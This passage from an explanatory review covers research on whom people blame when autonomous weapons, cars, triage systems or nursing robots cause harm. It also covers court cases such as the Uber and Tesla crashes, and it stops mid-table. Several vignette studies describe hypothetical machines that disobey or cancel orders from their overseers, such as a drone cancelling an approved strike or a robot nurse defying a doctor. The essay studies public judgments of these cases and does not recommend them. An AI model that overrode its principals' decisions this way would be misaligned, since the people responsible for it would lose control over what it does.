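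A human in the loop is not always necessary either. A ship's gun in automatic mode on an empty ocean can meet both conditions, although nobody approves the individual shots. It does what the officer who switched it on has good reason to want, and its actions trace back to her if she knows what it mistakes for a missile and accepts that she will answer for what it hits. This depends largely on the ocean being empty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if the cars have their own lanes.

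Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures can provide enough control in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, but they doubt that today's commanders could meet the tracing condition. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off at once. They also think current weapons could not meet the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings.

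Their conditions leave some difficult judgments open. A system has to track the "relevant" reasons "sufficiently", and people who disagree about the ethics of war will disagree about what that means. Critics of the responsibility gap can also object to the third version in the table, because the army that failed to train its commander looks negligent. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle which person in the army deserves blame, or how much. Experiments from 2026 have begun to test whether ordinary people assign blame according to tracking and tracing.

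Tracing has a practical advantage over most other ideas in this debate because an army can check it before anyone dies. The army can require a named person for each weapon, test what that person knows about its failures, and keep the weapon in storage if nobody passes.

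## Whom do people blame when a machine refuses or carries out a military order?

Even if an army decides in advance which officer will answer for a weapon, it cannot control whom the public blames when the weapon kills someone. Psychologists study this mostly through vignette experiments, in which participants read versions of a short story that differ in one or two details and then judge the characters. In most of these experiments, a majority of participants were willing to blame the machine itself, which many philosophers had expected people to find absurd.

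### A robot that withheld a prize

In 2012 a University of Washington team led by the psychologist Peter Kahn reported on 40 students who had each played a scavenger hunt with a humanlike robot called Robovie. Each student had two minutes to find objects from a list and needed seven to win $20. All of them found seven, but Robovie announced that they had found only five. The robot seemed to act by itself, although a researcher in another room was controlling it. Most students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% said that Robovie was at least somewhat to blame. They held it less accountable than they would a human, but more accountable than a vending machine.

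Kahn's team argued from this that the laws of armed conflict should take account of the moral accountability of robotic warriors. But the study involved only a lost prize, which is far from armed conflict. A student who put nearly all the blame on whoever built the robot would also count as holding it accountable "at least to some degree." The students had also just been chatting with Robovie, which probably made it easier to treat as a person than a drone would be.

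### Guilty minds

People may blame machines because they think machines have guilty minds (*mens rea*, in legal terms). Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with a story about a potato farm. A manager called Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee in some versions, a company in others, and in the rest a robot that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed. The analysis covered 513 Americans, who each read one of the twelve versions.

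Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it. Blame depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Setting the other factors aside, knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent explained about 4%. Participants also attributed roughly as much knowledge to the robot as to the human. A later screen let them rate more cautious statements, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but they did not prefer the cautious wording for the robot any more than for the human.

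When people fell ill, participants still blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company. They also blamed the robot less than they did when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people want to find a human who can really answer for the harm, so they are less willing to blame the machine. If so, the effect should matter in war, where a mistaken strike usually has victims. But they had not expected this result, and it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution. The p value was .047, just below the .05 threshold psychologists usually use, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time. When the robot did not know, the difference missed that threshold.

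In a second experiment with 347 people, Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* varied what the robot could understand. The simplest Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more advanced one had those concepts too and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced one also had something like emotions, having learned "distress" from experiences such as a low battery. All three knew there was a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater and used the fertiliser anyway.

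Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and the emotions made no further difference. Yet they judged the three robots' actions about equally wrong. People can apparently think a machine acted wrongly without blaming it much, so a survey that measures only judgments of wrongness may miss differences in blame.

Kneer and Stuart also concluded that a more sophisticated robot takes some blame away from the company that uses it. The evidence for this is weaker, as the differences in how much people blamed the company gave a p value of .055. Participants rated how much blame the company deserved for letting Jarvis manage the fields, and entrusting chemicals to a robot with no concept of human health is more careless. They may have blamed the company less because it had chosen a more suitable robot, without shifting any blame onto the machine.

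The wording of these stories can affect the answers, since saying that a robot "knows" something suggests to participants that it has a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that the pattern of judgments reversed once the researchers removed such language and clarified what they meant by moral responsibility. In the revised version, participants attributed more intention to both robots and humans when the results were good than when they were bad. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) connects blame with seeing a mind in the AI, and cites evidence that people also tend to blame AI when this suits their interests.

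### One miner or four

Even if people blame both humans and machines, they may blame them for different choices. This is a human-machine asymmetry, a difference in how people judge the same decision depending on whether a human or a machine made it. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) tested for this asymmetry in two online experiments with 316 participants. In the story they used, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a train that has lost its brakes and is about to kill the four miners on board. Switching the train to a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there.

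In the second experiment, participants rated blame from 0 to 100. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give these averages:

| | Switched the train | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 60 | 12 |
| Robot | 40 | 29 |

The repairman got 48 points more blame for acting than for doing nothing, while the robot got only 11 points more. Judgments of wrongness differed even more. Among participants who read about the repairman, 49% thought it wrong to switch the train and 15% thought it wrong not to. For the robot, the figures were 13% and 30%. People seemed more willing to forgive a human who couldn't bring himself to kill someone than a robot that did nothing.

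*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) found the asymmetry again in three studies. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) later compared American and Japanese participants and reported similar judgments in the two countries.

But the asymmetry disappeared when Scheutz and Malle changed a few sentences of the story. In the new version, the train slows down because it hits the single miner, so his death becomes the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. The 199 participants gave an average of 41.6 points of blame for switching the train and 21.5 for doing nothing, with no difference between human and robot. The new story also put more emphasis on saving lives, so the researchers could not tell which change had removed the asymmetry. Either way, the asymmetry does not seem to be a fixed feature of how people think about robots.

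### An approved strike with a child in the way

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) examined blame for military decisions in three surveys. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to decide whether to carry out an approved missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would put a child's life at risk, while cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Participants learned which choice the agent made, then judged whether it was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved.

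The experiment comes close to testing the refusal of an order but does not fully test it, because approving a strike is not quite the same as ordering one. A pilot who cancels an approved strike goes against what his superiors expected, but he may not have disobeyed anyone.

Many participants would not judge the machines morally, and the researchers left them out of the comparisons. Of those who read about the AI, 72% were comfortable judging it morally, compared with only 51% of those who read about the drone. The researchers suspected that "drone" makes people think of a passive metal device, whereas "AI" sounds more like something that makes decisions.

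The remaining participants applied the same norms to all three agents. More than 80% said the agent should launch the missile, and participants judged a given decision about equally wrong whether a human or a machine made it. But they blamed the human pilot much more for cancelling than for launching, while they blamed the machines about equally for either choice.

In the coal mine case, people were lenient towards a human who did nothing and harsh towards one who took a life to save others. The pilot who holds fire also declines to kill, but he gets more blame for it. A general preference for humans who refuse to kill cannot explain both results, so Malle and colleagues needed an explanation that depended on the military setting.

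### Reading the 7.2-point figures

The paper also reports the asymmetry in figures of 7.2 points "controlling for main effects", which are easy to misread. A main effect is an overall difference; for example, people might blame one agent more than another whatever it does, or blame one choice more than the other whoever makes it. To control for main effects, a researcher calculates the rating that each combination of agent and choice would have if only these overall differences existed, and subtracts it from the actual rating.

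The numbers from the coal mine show how this works, if we give the four averages equal weight. Their overall average is 35.25. The repairman's average is 36, and the average for switching the train is 50. If nothing else mattered, people would give the repairman who switched the train

36 + 50 − 35.25 = 50.75 points

They actually gave him 60, or 9.25 more. The same calculation gives −9.25 for both the repairman who did nothing and the robot that switched the train, and +9.25 for the robot that did nothing.

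The robot that did nothing therefore has a positive adjusted figure, even though people blamed it less (29 points) than the robot that acted (40 points). A claim such as "people blame robots more for doing nothing" can be true of the adjusted figures but not of the actual ratings.

The 7.2-point figures for the drone story also measure how far blame departs from what the overall differences would predict, not the gap in blame between cancelling and launching. For an ordinary pilot, that gap was more than 20 points.

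### Different norms or different justifications

Malle and colleagues considered two explanations for the asymmetry. People might think a human pilot has a stronger duty to launch than a machine does, so cancelling is worse when he does it. Or they might expect the same decision from both but accept different justifications for it.

The second explanation is that people are less inclined to see a machine than a human pilot as part of a chain of command. When a pilot launches a strike that his superiors approved, they share the blame for what happens to the child. If he cancels it, he can no longer share the blame with them, because he has replaced their judgment with his own and is responsible for the risk of a terrorist attack. If people do not think of a machine as having superiors in the same sense, approval does little to excuse it for launching, and cancelling against that approval adds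 little to its blame.

The second study tested the first explanation by asking what the agent should do. Large majorities favoured launching for both humans and machines, which is evidence against people holding them to different norms. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in a chapter with the same title as the earlier draft on the coal mine, still held that people impose the same norms on both. But asking which option is right does not measure how strong the duty is. Someone can think that both a pilot and a drone should launch, but that it is much more serious when the pilot fails to.

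To test the chain-of-command explanation, the third study had some participants read about a regular pilot and others about a pilot with full authority to decide for himself. Participants blamed the regular pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching. For the pilot with full authority, the gap was only 8.5 points. The explanation predicts this smaller gap, because a pilot who makes his own decisions can't shift blame for launching to his superiors or defy them by cancelling.

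That result is the best evidence for the explanation, but it is not strong. The effects were small, and one test the argument relies on had a p value of .07, above the usual threshold. The third study also changed only the human's position. It suggests that people judge a human with fewer ties to the hierarchy more like a machine, but it does not show that they judge machines as they do because machines lack such ties.

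The exclusions are a bigger problem. The researchers assigned participants to the stories at random so that the groups would be alike, but then removed about half of the people who had read about the drone. Those who remained were willing to treat a machine as a moral agent, and they may differ from the average participant in other ways. If they think of machines as more human, for instance, the real asymmetry could be larger than the one in the results. The findings also describe only people willing to blame a machine. After a real strike, the others would probably blame someone else.

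The drone story limits what we can conclude, because most participants agreed with the chain of command that launching was right. A soldier's refusal matters most when orders conflict with people's moral views, as when superiors approve a strike that most people would call a crime. People might praise a pilot who cancelled that strike, and his superiors' approval might no longer excuse a pilot who launched it. The law on superior orders likewise does not excuse soldiers who carry out manifestly unlawful orders. The drone story does not show whether the public would agree, or whether it would give a machine credit for refusing.

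The version published as a book chapter, *AI in the Sky* (2019), presents three studies with the same design and main conclusions. Its abstract repeats how many respondents were comfortable judging the machines but no longer mentions that more than 80% favoured launching, so someone who read only the abstract would not learn that cancelling was the unpopular choice. Because the chapter reports the same research, it should not count as independent confirmation.

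### Giving the machine a rank

If a machine's place outside the hierarchy explains how people blame it, giving it a rank should change their judgments. Gall and Stanton (2024) tried something close to this in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. They analysed data from 31 people who played a simple air-traffic game with an AI teammate. The players guided aircraft past a danger zone to a landing strip, and the teammate recommended routes that they could accept or ignore. Each player had a two-star rank, while the teammate had one, two or three stars on its shirt and looked like either a human or a machine.

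After each of the 24 rounds, players rated on a seven-point scale how much the teammate was to blame for the team's problems. They blamed a human-like teammate with three stars 0.62 points more than one with a single star, and 0.92 points more in difficult rounds. Average blame for the machine-like teammates hardly differed between the highest and lowest rank. Some players said they had "expected more from 3-star agents", although every teammate had the same error rates.

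This looks like the way people treat a boss, but the evidence for it is weak. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate had been a leader or a follower, players gave almost the same answer for every rank. The stars had apparently not made anyone see the three-star teammate as a leader, and the researchers advise caution about any result that involves rank. More than half of the 0.62-point difference also comes from just one of the four types of round, the difficult ones with passengers on board.

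The teammate's rank also gave it no real authority. It could not give orders, and a two-star player could ignore a three-star teammate's recommendation without penalty. The experiment suggests that people may expect more of a machine that looks human and has a senior rank. It does not test whether superiors' approval protects a machine from blame, as it could protect the pilot in the drone story.

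### Does the asymmetry hold up?

Experiments since 2023 have changed the drone study's setting or question, and their results are mixed. In one experiment from *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), about 195 participants rated an AI's decision as less moral than a human's, with averages of 53 and 62, whether the agent acted or did nothing. Their judgments of whether the decision was wrong or permissible did not differ between the AI and the human. This fits the drone study, which also found no difference in wrongness, but blame can differ even when wrongness does not.

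*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) is a more direct challenge. In its first two studies, people blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine. The paper concludes that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

This could still fit the chain-of-command explanation. A pilot who cancels an approved strike may break two norms, one about preventing an attack and one about respecting his superiors' decision. If people think only the first applies to a drone, then in their view the pilot has broken more norms and deserves more blame, and blame would still depend on the norms each agent broke. Asking what the agent should do would not reveal this, because both norms favour launching. A better test would ask participants directly whether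 the pilot and the drone each owe obedience to the officers who approved the strike.

Other work suggests that the asymmetry depends on the type of decision. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes a sea rescue in which two drunk people have caused an accident that also endangers an innocent person. People disapproved of a robot that saved the two drunk people instead of the innocent one, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Yet people accept disobedience from both human and robot nurses when an order might violate a patient's autonomy. A general dislike of machine decisions would not produce this pattern.

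Zhou (2025) reviews 162 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to humans in matched one-to-one interactions. On average, people attributed less agency and less responsibility to the artificial agents. This agrees with the military case that Kneer and Christen tested, where participants held an AI pilot less responsible than a human one for bombing surrendering soldiers. It is also compatible with the drone study, because machines can be held less responsible on average and still get relatively more blame for one particular choice. Most of the reviewed evidence comes from non-military settings, and someone who has just worked with a chatbot is thinking about different things than someone reading about a child's death.

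The drone study's most important result for armies is that approval from superiors seems to protect a human pilot from blame more than it protects a machine. If so, replacing the pilot with a drone would not change which decision most people think is right, but it would change how they assign blame for carrying it out. The surveys measured how much people blamed whoever made the final decision, but not how much they blamed the officers who had approved the strike.

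## Where does the blame go when a human is added or removed?

After a real accident, people can blame the person or machine that made the final decision, as well as whoever built the machine, bought it or was supposed to supervise it. Several experiments have therefore used stories with more than one possible culprit and varied what the human does.

### A nurse in, on or out of the loop

A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two experiments about a hospital that uses AI for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The AI wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated how morally responsible the AI, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it were.

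In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Participants held the AI about equally responsible in all three. Their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were also much the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it. When she was out of the loop, these ratings changed, the nurse's by more than 1.39 standard deviations and those of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73.

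The abstract gives the size of these changes but not their direction. The nurse's responsibility almost certainly fell, since she no longer had a part in the decision. Participants probably held the IT staff and the board more responsible, because they had left the system to run unsupervised, but that is an inference from the story.

Participants did not treat the difference between in and on the loop as important, although lawmakers and armies do. If the result holds, a hospital that stopped asking a nurse to approve each classification and told her to watch a screen instead would reduce her control but not her blame. With about 87 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The second experiment, with 520 people, found the same general pattern, so a large difference is unlikely.

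The second experiment also varied whether the system met the conditions of tracking (it responded to the reasons people care about) and tracing (someone involved understood it and its likely effects). Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system did not meet these conditions. The difference explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board that was left after accounting for the other factors, though the abstract calls these effects pronounced. Ratings of the AI and the nurse showed no measurable effect.

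Participants therefore did not excuse the nurse on the grounds that other people had built or bought a bad system. That may be unfair to her if the system's faults made its mistake harder to notice. If the faults did not affect what she could see, participants had no reason to judge her differently. The wording of the stories would show which was the case, but the abstract does not include it.

### Two drivers and one pedestrian

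Car crashes allow a cleaner comparison because a human and a machine can do exactly the same job. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with two drivers, one who drives and one who monitors and steps in after an error, and either can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot drives while a human monitors, whereas Toyota's "Guardian Angel" system monitors while a human drives.

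The car kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the monitor steers into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the monitor fails to swerve. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings, which did not differ significantly, and called the result blame.

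The first study had 786 American participants. After a bad intervention, they gave the monitor between 81 and 87 points and the main driver between 16 and 22. Which of them was the machine made no significant difference. People were willing to blame a machine for a death when it alone had made the mistake.

After a missed intervention, when both drivers had made a mistake, the averages were:

| Main driver | Monitor | Blame of main driver | Blame of monitor |
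|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine got 10 to 15 points less blame when it shared the car with a human than when it shared it with another machine. The human got about as much blame with a machine in the car as with another human, so we can't say that the machine's blame moved to the human. People rated both drivers as equally competent, so perceived competence doesn't explain the difference, and Awad and colleagues leave the reason open.

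In their second study, 779 people assigned blame after a car failed to swerve. When the car was fully autonomous and the passenger had no role in driving, participants gave the passenger 33 points of blame and the car or its manufacturer 76. When a human was monitoring the car and also failed to swerve, the human got 70 points and the car or manufacturer 60. Adding a human monitor therefore raised the human's blame by more than it lowered the blame on the car or manufacturer.

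A driver who made the same mistake alone in an ordinary car got 76 points, only slightly more than the monitor. Yet monitoring is in some ways harder than driving, because people are bad at staying alert for rare events when they have nothing else to do. The story did not mention this difficulty, so participants may not have thought of it.

The human-machine difference disappeared in a third study, with 973 people, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. What counts as a mistake is much less obvious in a dilemma like that, so the difference may apply only when both drivers have clearly done something wrong.

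### Does more blame for one mean less for the other?

If people had a fixed amount of blame to assign, blaming the human more would mean blaming the machine less. Meier and colleagues found some support for this in their third study, where a human and a machine acted independently and neither supervised the other. More blame for one meant less for the other, regardless of which was the human.

The car studies instead found a one-sided effect, in which having a human partner reduced the blame on the machine but having a machine partner did not reduce the blame on the human. The difference in supervision does not easily explain this, because the machine in the car got less blame both as main driver and as monitor. The passage of time might explain it, since the car studies date from 2017 and Awad and colleagues wondered whether the effect would last once people were used to dealing with machines.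 Running the same stories again with new participants would help to test that.

The triage experiments do not fit the idea of a fixed amount of blame to be shared either. The nurse's blame rating changed a great deal when she left the loop, but the AI's stayed the same. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 people in total, suggests one possible reason. Some participants thought a machine was a suitable target for blame, and they blamed it as much as they blamed the people involved. The others did not blame it at all. If most people decide in advance whether machines can be blamed, giving the nurse a bigger or smaller role would not change how much they blame the AI.

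Lima and colleagues also found that participants put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users of a harmful system. When the AI's stated reason for its decision was openly discriminatory, such as the person's race or gender, participants blamed developers and users more but did not blame the machine more. This resembles the triage result, where bad system design increased blame for the designers and buyers but did not change blame for the AI.

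### Handing the decision over

Someone who expects a decision to go badly may want to leave the loop to avoid blame. When Lufthansa's fares jumped after a rival airline collapsed in 2017, the company blamed its automated booking system, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested that claim in an experiment with 149 people at a German university.

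Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or someone else's would determine another participant's bonus. For some, the alternative was another person in the room. For the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people did, and everyone saw a chart of its past performance. Participants then said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had decided for them, depending on the choice and the result. The limit was 40 units, worth €4. The average rewards were:

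| | Own answer wrong | Delegate's answer wrong | Own answer right | Delegate's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a person | 7.3 | 8.3 | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Delegate was an algorithm | 8.5 | 13.0 | 23.8 | 27.0 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm got 4.4 units more than people who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference (p = .041). Those who had delegated to a person got only 1 unit more than people who had relied on their own work, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape some blame by delegating to a machine but not by delegating to another person.

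The figures support this only weakly. The researchers tested each difference separately, but not whether the difference for the algorithm was larger than the one for the person. People who delegated to the algorithm also got 3.2 units more when the answer was right. That difference was not significant, but it was nearly as large as the one after a wrong answer, so participants may have liked the choice to use the algorithm regardless of the result. The average payment was a reward even after failure, so hardly anyone was punished severely.

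Participants did not seem to expect any protection. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to another person, but the difference was not significant. People delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers.

### When the AI only advises

Hospitals often have the AI make a recommendation and leave the decision to a doctor. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people find this more acceptable than a decision by the AI itself. In the study's story, set in 2051, a patient has been in a coma for five years. A senior physician or an AI recommends turning off life support, and a junior physician or a robot physician then makes the decision.

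In two of the studies, participants approved of turning off life support most when both the adviser and the decision-maker were human. Compared with cases where an AI advised a human or a robot, approval on a seven-point scale was 0.57 points higher among 285 Finnish participants and 0.77 points higher among 401 English speakers. A third study, with 1,154 people, added a case in which a human advised a robot. Approval was again highest with two humans and lowest with two machines. It fell whether the AI was the adviser or the decision-maker, so giving a human the final say did not fully restore approval.

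When the decision was to keep life support on, however, people approved equally no matter who advised and who decided. The gap between human and robot doctors also shrank or disappeared in a later study that described them as equally competent. So people may have worried mainly about a mistake that nobody could undo.

Laakasuo and colleagues measured approval of the decision, not blame. Someone who dislikes a decision based on an AI's advice may think the junior physician who followed the advice did nothing wrong, or that she should have known better. The researchers also call their results exploratory, because none of their predictions held up consistently.

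### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel misled the operators, because it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed. No instrument directly showed the water level in the reactor core. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.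 Many early accounts blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission agreed that the operators had made the accident much worse, but it also criticised their training, their instructions and the design of the control room.

Elish's idea includes claims about both control and blame, so a high blame rating alone is not enough to confirm it. In the car studies, nothing in the story prevented the human monitor from swerving, so participants who gave that person 70 points may have been right.

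TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes better evidence from an experiment on partially automated driving. Participants blamed the driver most for crashes, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid them. The researchers call this mismatch between blame and control a culpability gap.

The triage experiments partly support a general tendency to blame the nearest human, since the nurse was blamed no less when she was only watching or when others had failed to design the system properly. Other results count against it. Participants blamed the machine heavily when it alone had steered into a pedestrian. They gave the passenger in a fully autonomous car less than half as much blame as the car or its maker. In both the triage and the discrimination experiments, they blamed the people behind the system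 more when its faults came to light.

Humans seem to attract blame when they have a job in the system and fail at it. People do not blame them merely for being nearby, but when the job is to catch errors, people may take too little account of how hard it is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that arrangements with a human in the loop can fail for reasons outside that person's control, and argues that the law should avoid scapegoating them.

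### The safety driver in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not prepared it for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut its test-car crews from two people to one. According to the board, Vasquez was distracted by her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

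The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its poor supervision of drivers, and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury decided how to divide the fault.

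The Uber crash is often given as a clear example of a moral crumple zone. But Vasquez, who was sitting in the car, had more control than Elish's definition suggests. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact, so Vasquez deserved some blame. The stronger complaint is that Uber had given one person the tedious job of waiting for its software to fail, without doing enough to make sure that she could do it or was doing it, and that she is the only person who was convicted of a crime.

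### The jury in Florida

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when the driver also made a mistake. They pointed to the first fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, after which news outlets repeated a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence that he had. Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

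A federal jury in Miami reached a different result on 1 August 2025, in a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and into a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The plaintiffs argued that the company had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

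The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, the driver, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

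The jury's order of blame matches the car studies, in which participants blamed the human monitor more than the machine after both had failed. But the jury was not lenient with Tesla, and McGee is a poor example of someone blamed without having had control, because he was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road. One verdict cannot show what juries usually do, and this jury could punish the company separately, which participants in the car studies could not.

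The jurors also knew far more than a reader of a short story. The plaintiffs' experts had recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find, including what the software had detected before the crash. People can blame a machine's makers for a failure only if they find out about it, and the makers often control the records.

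## What changes when the order also comes from a machine?

In the drone story, people had approved the missile strike, and the only machine was the one that might carry it out. An AI can also give the instructions, to a person or to another machine. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2022), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues examined this in a hospital setting, using interviews and a series of experiments based on versions of one story.

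In a scenario set in 2035, a patient in compulsory treatment refuses to take a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, Lena, that the patient must have it. Lena is a 35-year-old woman in some versions and a robot in others. The woman knows from experience that the patient could do without the medicine, and the robot has this information in its database. The nurse then either obeys and forces the patient to take it, or disobeys and respects the refusal.

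### Interviews in Finnish care homes

An anthropologist first read the story to 30 residents of nine care homes in southern Finland. The residents' average age was 80, and all heard the version in which a robot forces the patient to take the medicine. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Many thought so much about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

The anthropologist then asked them to imagine a human nurse doing the same thing. Some found this worse, because a human would know that she was violating the patient's will. Many others preferred the human, since she could ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient. They saw a robot as a cold machine that nobody could negotiate with.

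About two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the robot's actions, and many insisted that the robot was not responsible. When they imagined a human nurse, about half held her responsible, but the residents still gave the doctor a large share of the responsibility. Thirty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the residents were much older than the participants in most online surveys, who are often willing to blame a machine. But these interviews are the only part of the paper that reports what anyone thought of the person who gave the order.

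### The robot that obeyed

In the experiments, each participant read one version of the story and rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, such as that it was "morally right", "necessary" or "inhumane". Laakasuo and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for better conduct. The first three experiments, which the paper numbers 2 to 4 because the interviews were Study 1, all found that participants rated the robot lower than the human for obeying:

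| | People analysed | What else varied | Robot's rating for forcing the medicine, compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 lower |
| Study 3 | 981 | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 lower if competent, 0.68 lower if incompetent |
| Study 4 | 267 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 lower if the patient lived, 0.70 lower if the patient died |

When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, participants rated the human and the robot about equally, so they did not simply dislike robots making medical decisions. Low competence does not explain the result either, because a robot whose colleagues praised its precision still lost more than half a point for obeying.

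Study 3 also showed that people do not always want a human nurse to follow her conscience. They rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying than for disobeying, perhaps because they did not trust her to know when the doctor was wrong. A supplementary experiment with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, found the same reversal when the human nurse was unpopular and sometimes late for work, but neither experiment found it for the robot.

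In Study 4, the patient's death came from a sudden illness that the story did not connect with the medicine. Participants still rated every nurse lower when the patient died, an effect that philosophers call moral luck. *Can robots have morals?*, a University of Helsinki statement about the research, adds that people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot for the patient's fate. People can therefore judge a robot's action more harshly and still hold a human more responsible, so the obedient robot's low ratings do not show that people blamed it more.

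The wording may have contributed to the gap. In these stories the human nurse "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that one option is better. Calculation may sound especially cold when it leads to a patient being forced to swallow something. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the robot also calculated when it respected the patient, and participants did not rate it lower for that.

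### A doctor that is also an AI

Study 5 varied who gave the order. Laakasuo and colleagues recruited 500 people online, with an average age of 29, and randomly assigned each to one of eight versions of the story. The versions differed in whether the nurse was a human or a robot, whether the nurse obeyed or disobeyed, and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an advanced AI called Walter. About 62 people read each version and rated the nurse on the same ten statements.

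The results are F values, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. A larger F is harder to explain by chance, and in a study of this size, an F above about 3.9 passes the usual .05 threshold. An interaction means that the effect of one detail depends on another. For example, obeying might harm a robot's rating more than a human's.

| Effect on the nurse's rating | F |
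|---|---|
| Disobeying or obeying | 103.57 |
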